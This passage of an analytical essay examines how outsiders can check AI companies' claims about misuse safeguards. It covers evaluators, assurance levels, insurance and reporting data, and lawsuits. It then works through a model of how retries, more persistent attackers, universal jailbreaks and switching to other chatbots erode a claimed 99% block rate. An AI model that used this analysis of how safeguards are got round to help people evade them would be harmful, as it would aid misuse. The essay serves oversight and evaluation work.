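METR chose to examine research speed and model behaviour. An evaluator with the same access to the classifier logs might have caught the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, which left 133 million contractor exchanges unscreened. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic missed the gap for eleven months, and that disclosing it led the company to raise its rating of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic is now also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio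 and the consultancy Accenture. Whether such a team catches the next gap depends on whether someone asks it to check the affected safeguard.

### Evidence or verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but gives only her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that much of the talk about "verifying" AI companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute and no company's claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have evaluators work like scientists, who form hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders would then have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had judged difficult questions well. Publishing the evidence would also expose evaluators who are lazy or too friendly to the company.

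Anthropic says it can't share everything because some details would help malicious users and others, such as how much computing power it spends on training, are commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong for misuse safeguards, since a list of attacks that work would help attackers. It is much weaker for summary figures, because publishing how many attempts testers made, how long each tester spent and how many harmless requests the company's system refused wouldn't help anybody break in.

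Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, and suggests that the US Congress should demand the full version. A committee with subpoena power could read what METR read, though few of its members could interpret it without METR's help.

### Levels of assurance

Outside reviews differ so much in depth that a reader learns very little from the phrase "independently assessed". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to label how much confidence an audit deserves.

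| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on what the company supplies, mostly about a particular system | The peak of current practice, and their recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
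| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If only an audit at the highest level (the bottom row) can rule out deception, and nobody can yet perform one, then every existing audit depends to some extent on the company having handed over honest and complete records. Accountants have a similar limitation, but they can compare a company's books with bank statements and suppliers' invoices. Auditors of AI safeguards have few such independent records.

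Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list its assumptions and expire when one of them stops holding, for example because the company has released a new model. They would have auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. A non-profit body, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms, would audit the auditors. They acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

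Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could end up doing the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so they have an interest in more audits being done. The levels are still useful, mainly because they would stop a company from presenting a light review as a deep one.

Companies have adopted outside evaluation more visibly than the assurance levels. Anthropic has signed what it calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic summarises it, the pledge doesn't specify how deep the evaluation must be, so either reading one document or conducting an eleven-week investigation could satisfy it. METR's access at Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1 and to resemble AAL-2 in the amount of non-public information, but each investigation covers one question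 rather than the whole company. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators, while doubts remained about the field's independence and the state of its science.

### What insurers know

Insurers can check a security measure against the money their customers lost, which testers don't see. Woods and Seymour compared evidence from academics, security vendors and insurers, and found that the three agreed fairly well in ranking the closing of needless entry points first and prompt patching second. Insurers' claims records also showed two things that vendors had little reason to look for. Firms that had moved their email to the cloud made fewer claims, as did firms that avoided certain makers' VPNs (software for connecting to an office network from outside).

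Multifactor login protected whole organisations less well than single accounts, because many organisations had applied it unevenly. Microsoft's estimated break-in rates for 2022 were about 1% for accounts without a second login step and 0.008% for accounts with one. If the risk to each account is independent, a company with 200 unprotected accounts would have an 87% chance of at least one break-in over the period. Protecting all 200 would cut that to 1.6%, but protecting only 190 would leave it at 11%. Whether it protected 190 accounts or all 200, the company could truthfully tell its insurer that it uses multifactor login. Woods and Seymour concluded that how an organisation implements a measure matters more than whether it has one.

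Claims data also have gaps, because they cover only firms that buy insurance and only losses above the excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Suppose an attack costs a firm $15,000 without good backups and $8,000 with them. If 100 firms of each kind are attacked and the excess is $10,000, the insurer receives 100 claims from firms without backups and none from firms with them. Backups then appear to prevent every attack, although they only cut the cost of each one by 47%. Insurers also often refuse to cover firms that lack basic measures, so they have few unprotected customers for comparison.

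Insurers lose money if they overrate a product, but they also attract customers by publishing good security research. They have the most reason to keep private the research that would help them most in setting prices.

Insurers may not be able to help much with checking figures on AI misuse for a while. They have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests. Insurers collect no claims on the risks they exclude. The victims of misuse are also seldom the AI company's customers. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a scam, the victim's bank records the loss without knowing whether a model helped, or which one.

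### Reports required by law

A legal duty to report can cover every company, and it works best when a regulator fixes the definitions. European payment fraud data are a good model. Payment firms must give regulators their fraud and total payments for each channel, in common categories, so the EBA and ECB could compare fraud rates with and without an authentication check. The rules exclude payments that a bank blocked before any money moved. This keeps repeated attempts from inflating the totals, but it also means the data can't show how much fraud the banks prevented. US crash reporting is less complete, because carmakers must report crashes that involve driver assistance but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

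The newer AI laws require documents rather than measurements. Stelling and colleagues summarise the requirements for safety frameworks in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These frameworks are the policies in which companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks.

| Rule | What the company must provide | Who sees it | What is missing for judging a measure |
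|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment fraud reporting | Fraud and total payments, by channel | Regulators, who publish totals | Fraud prevented |
| US crash reporting | Crashes with driver assistance on | Regulator | Miles driven |
| California's SB 53 | Its own safety framework, including for models used internally | The public | A common measure of safeguards |
| EU code of practice | A framework that meets set criteria | The EU's AI Office | A common measure of safeguards |

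SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and to state how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. Signatories to the European code give the AI Office a report on each model, and publish a shortened version only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The public therefore learns more under SB 53, though the AI Office may learn more under the code.

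Neither rule obliges a company to publish an attack success rate, the number of tries behind it or the share of harmless requests it refuses. Two companies can comply with SB 53 and still leave a reader unable to compare them. A regulator could fix this with little effort by copying the payment rules and asking every large developer for a few figures, with definitions. It could start with total requests, blocked requests and the results of rechecking a random sample of each.

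SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaches its own framework. That gives companies a reason to promise little, since a company that wrote "we may consider pausing" is safer than one that wrote "we will pause". Stelling and colleagues found commitments so vague that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept them, and noted that what counts as a breach is legally unclear. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. The fine is also small for large developers, which SB 53 defines as those with revenue above $500 million a year, because $1 million is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

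### Penalties for false claims

Regulators can use consumer protection law to punish a misleading figure even if no law required its publication. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, of overstating how well they detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. One school's scanner had missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing. In the settlement, Evolv agreed not to make unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine. The company replied that the case concerned its past marketing language, not the usefulness of its scanners. That is partly fair, because the FTC only had to argue that Evolv lacked evidence for the detection rate it implied, not establish the true rate.

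The FTC has since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in October 2026. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Those documents would let it compare what the companies published with what they knew at the time, which no outside tester can do. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Axios.

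Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide. Courts have not yet ruled on these claims. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. "Industry-leading" is a claim about effectiveness, and OpenAI would need to compare its product with other companies' products to support it.

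Penalties of this kind may lead companies to publish less, because a company that reports a specific figure, such as a recall of 98.7%, can be proved wrong. Lawyers will prefer "robust safeguards" to a percentage with a method attached. Readers would lose the figures with enough detail to criticise, including many of those that outsiders have corrected.

Economists usually reply that customers should assume the worst of a company that stays silent, which gives any company with a decent figure a reason to publish it. That works only if customers notice the silence and can verify the figures that are published, and most customers can't do this for AI safeguards. Compulsory reporting is more direct because it removes the option of silence. SB 53 also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Regulators could go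 further by protecting any company that published its method, counts and known gaps alongside an estimate that later proved wrong, and penalising only companies that left out what they knew.

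## One claim worked from headline to estimate

Suppose an AI company announces that its safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests. The company and the numbers in the calculation below are made up, except for findings credited to a source. The calculation illustrates how the six checks fit together and which unknowns matter most, and readers with better numbers can substitute them.

Take 1,000 people who want a model's help with something harmful. A person "gets through" if a model gives them an answer they can use. At face value, the claim means 10 people get through and the company stops 990.

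### From 99% to 73%

The first step is to write the percentage as a fraction. The company wrote 10,000 harmful requests, sent each one to the model once and counted 100 useful answers. The 99% therefore means that 9,900 of the 10,000 test requests got no useful answer, not that 99% of people would fail to get one.

The baseline is what the model would do with the safeguard off. The company doesn't publish that, so the calculation assumes an unprotected model would help all 1,000 people. This favours the company, because if the model were too weak to answer half the requests, 500 people would have failed even with the safeguard off.

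The next step is to estimate who is making the requests. This example assumes that 600 people try once each, with requests much like those in the test, and six succeed. The other 400 have a definite goal, and their requests are harder to recognise than those in the test, so 2% of their tries succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers specify which attackers they are considering when they state what a safeguard must do. A claim about "harmful requests" doesn't specify the attackers, so readers have to guess the split.

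The calculation has to count retries before displacement, because people usually look for another model after this one has refused them. Each of the 400 tries 20 times. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, so about 133 of them get through. Of the 861 people still without an answer, 30% go to another company's model, and half of those get what they want there.

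| Step | People who have got through | People stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claim at face value | 10 | 990 |
| 400 people ask harder questions, everyone tries once | 14 | 986 |
| Those 400 try 20 times each | 139 | 861 |
| 30% of those stopped move, and half of them succeed | 268 | 732 |

The net effect is that 73% of people go without help, not 99%.

The company could easily miss this in its logs. If the persistent people stop asking once they succeed, the full group of 1,000 sends about 7,250 requests in total and 139 people get a useful answer, so the live block rate is 98.1%. That seems to roughly confirm the 99% figure, although 14% of the people got through.

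Blocking a request doesn't necessarily stop the person who sent it. In spring 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, triggered the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They still got information from each that could help somebody carry out an attack, in under 12 hours. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but if a safeguard blocks an attacker's first 19 requests and lets the 20th through, its block rate is 95% even though the attacker got help.

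The 30% figure for those who move is a guess, but it shouldn't be zero. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted a group that Anthropic had also flagged, which suggests that the group was using both companies' tools. Each company could count that group as a success.

There is slightly more evidence on how movers fare, and it suggests that half may be too low. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarises tests in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as people planning violence. Eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, including Meta AI in 97% and Perplexity in 100%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. A chatbot can help in one response without helping somebody finish a plan, and the models may have improved since. But movers can choose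 where to go, and those who pick the model that helps most often will do better than average.

The sixth check is who outside the company could correct these figures. An outsider who reread a sample of the test answers might change the 1%. FAR.AI's automated graders missed nearly a quarter of the successful attacks in its tests. If this company's grader missed the same share, the true failure rates would be about 30% higher than reported, and the final result would drop from 73% to 70%.

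### Which unknown matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were. The ranges are guesses too.

| Unknown | Value used | Favourable value | People stopped | Unfavourable value | People stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who move to another model | 30% | 10% | 82% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of movers who succeed there | 50% | 20% | 81% | 100% | 60% |
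| Tries by each persistent person | 20 | 5 | 81% | 50 | 63% |
| Success per try for persistent people | 2% | 1% | 78% | 5% | 63% |
| Number of persistent people | 400 | 200 | 79% | 600 | 68% |
| Block rate for people who try once | 99% | 99.9% | 74% | 95% | 71% |

The advertised number, in the bottom row, hardly affects the result. Making the safeguard ten times better against people who try once would raise the result by less than a percentage point. Even a safeguard that never failed would stop only 85% of people if 15% of those it blocked found help elsewhere.

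Several assumptions can be wrong at once, so the same 99% is compatible with very different outcomes. If the company cuts people off after five tries and only 10% move elsewhere, 91% of people go without help. If persistent people still get their 20 tries, but 60% of those stopped move elsewhere and 80% of those who move succeed, 45% go without help.

The 133 also depends on how similar a person's 20 tries are. If all 20 were effectively the same request, only eight of the 400 people would get through and the final result would be 84%. If somebody published a universal jailbreak and all 400 used it, the result would fall to 50% until the company blocked it. The average over a year would be 71% if that took a month and 62% if it took six months.

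Movement to other models has the largest effect, but the company can't measure it from its own logs. A better first request to the company is the share of people who asked for something harmful and eventually got it, counting all their tries. That figure replaces the table's rows for tries, success per try and number of persistent people. With all three at their favourable values the result is 83%, and with all three at their unfavourable values it is 38%. The two rows about other models together give a similar range, from 84% to 34%, but a regulator or trade body is better placed to answer questions about those.

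The company could estimate the per-person figure. Of the 139 people who got through, 14 succeeded on their first try and about 125 were refused at least once before succeeding. Reviewers who read what happened next in every account with a blocked request would therefore find about nine in ten of the people who got through. They would miss anyone who opened a new account for each try, and they would intrude on some innocent users. A random sample of the accounts would be enough for an estimate.

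### What would raise the estimate

Some people never try because they expect a refusal or a report to the police. Suppose 1,250 people would have asked an unprotected model, but 250 of them were deterred. Adding them to the 732 gives 982 of 1,250, or 79%. But if those 250 looked for help elsewhere as often as the people the company refused, the figure would be 76%.

Bans help by limiting tries, so cutting people off after five raises the result to 81%. If everyone who lost an account opened one more, the result would be 78%. Some banned users do come back. For example, OpenAI says a probable Russian influence operation had returned after an earlier ban.

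A ban also leaves the person free to act, even though it counts as a success in a tally of banned accounts. This matters most when the danger is violence. In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence in a ChatGPT account and closed it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to a Korean legal column by 정 (2026), *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*.

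OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal threshold for contacting the police. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province has sued the company for failing to notify the authorities. Nobody has yet established whether a tip-off would have prevented the attack.

In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure. A reader would want to know how many cases staff reviewed, how many referrals the police followed up, and how many they already knew about. In the invented example, if the company reported 20 of the 268 people who got help and the police stopped 10 of them, the result would rise by only one percentage point, to 74%. The effect on harm could be much larger if the company reported the people most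 likely to act.

Some refusals also change what a person does next. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. A block rate counts a refusal the same whether or not the person takes that help and stops.

### People who would have failed anyway

So far the calculation has counted people who got an answer, and most of them would never have done any harm with it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 would carry out the harm if a model helped everybody, and 10 of them would do so with no help. The safeguard can then prevent at most 40 harmful acts. If the 50 are spread evenly through the 1,000, stopping 73% of people prevents 29 acts and leaves 21. If all 50 are among the 400 who keep trying, the safeguard still stops 73% of the 1,000 but prevents only 23 acts.

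Other defences can still stop someone who gets past one. The influence campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. OpenAI reports that the operator said social media platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and OpenAI found little sign that the campaign had any effect. Counting that operator as having succeeded elsewhere would suit a measure of access to help but would mostly be wrong for a measure of harm.

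*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), is the closest published model of this whole calculation. It measures a safeguard by the time it adds for an attacker rather than the share of requests it blocks. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and could get five a day from an unprotected model, which would take 20 days. If testers find that getting round the safeguard for those answers takes another 30 days, the novice needs 50 days in total. If 400 people would persist for 20 days but only 60 would persist for 50, the safeguard cuts the number who get all 100 answers by 85%.

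The risk model then subtracts the risk that would exist if the company had never released the assistant. This avoids blaming the company for people who would have succeeded without the assistant. But a developer could count rivals' models as part of this existing risk, which would make its own contribution look small because its rivals' safeguards were weak.

When the company would have closed a tester's account, the tester keeps it and time is added to their score instead. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks. This is a sensible way to give the company credit for its bans without stalling the main test.

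Clymer and colleagues call their work a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and that applies at least as well to the invented example here. They also warn against responding to uncertainty with ever more pessimistic assumptions, since a developer that keeps raising false alarms will burden itself unnecessarily. They defend the model mainly by arguing that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That seems right for this example, mostly because writing down the steps shows which missing number to ask for.

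### Questions to ask

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they share, so readers will often have to fill gaps. The defaults in the last column are rules of thumb, somewhat pessimistic about the test and neutral about the rest. Applying them all lowers the 99% claim to about 70%.

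| Check | Question to ask | Figure that would answer it | If the company doesn't give it, assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company counted | 99% of which requests? | Requests sent and useful answers given, with a sample graded by hand | A test set, with failures 30% more common than reported |
| Baseline | What happens with the safeguard off? | Success rate on the same requests without it | The model would have helped everyone, and the 99% is a test score, not a measure of harm prevented |
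| Who is asking | Does the 99% hold for determined people? | Block rate for accounts that have already had a request blocked | Determined people succeed twice as often per try |
| Where attackers went | What do people do after a refusal? | Similar requests to the company's other models, and totals from all companies | 30% move and half of them succeed, or all of them if a weaker model offers the same help |
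| Retries | What share of people get through in the end? | Share who succeed within 1, 10 and 100 tries, and the limit per account | Determined people make 20 independent tries, with no limit |
| Who can check | Who outside the company has seen the records? | The evaluator's name, access and redactions | Nobody has, so every other answer is unconfirmed |
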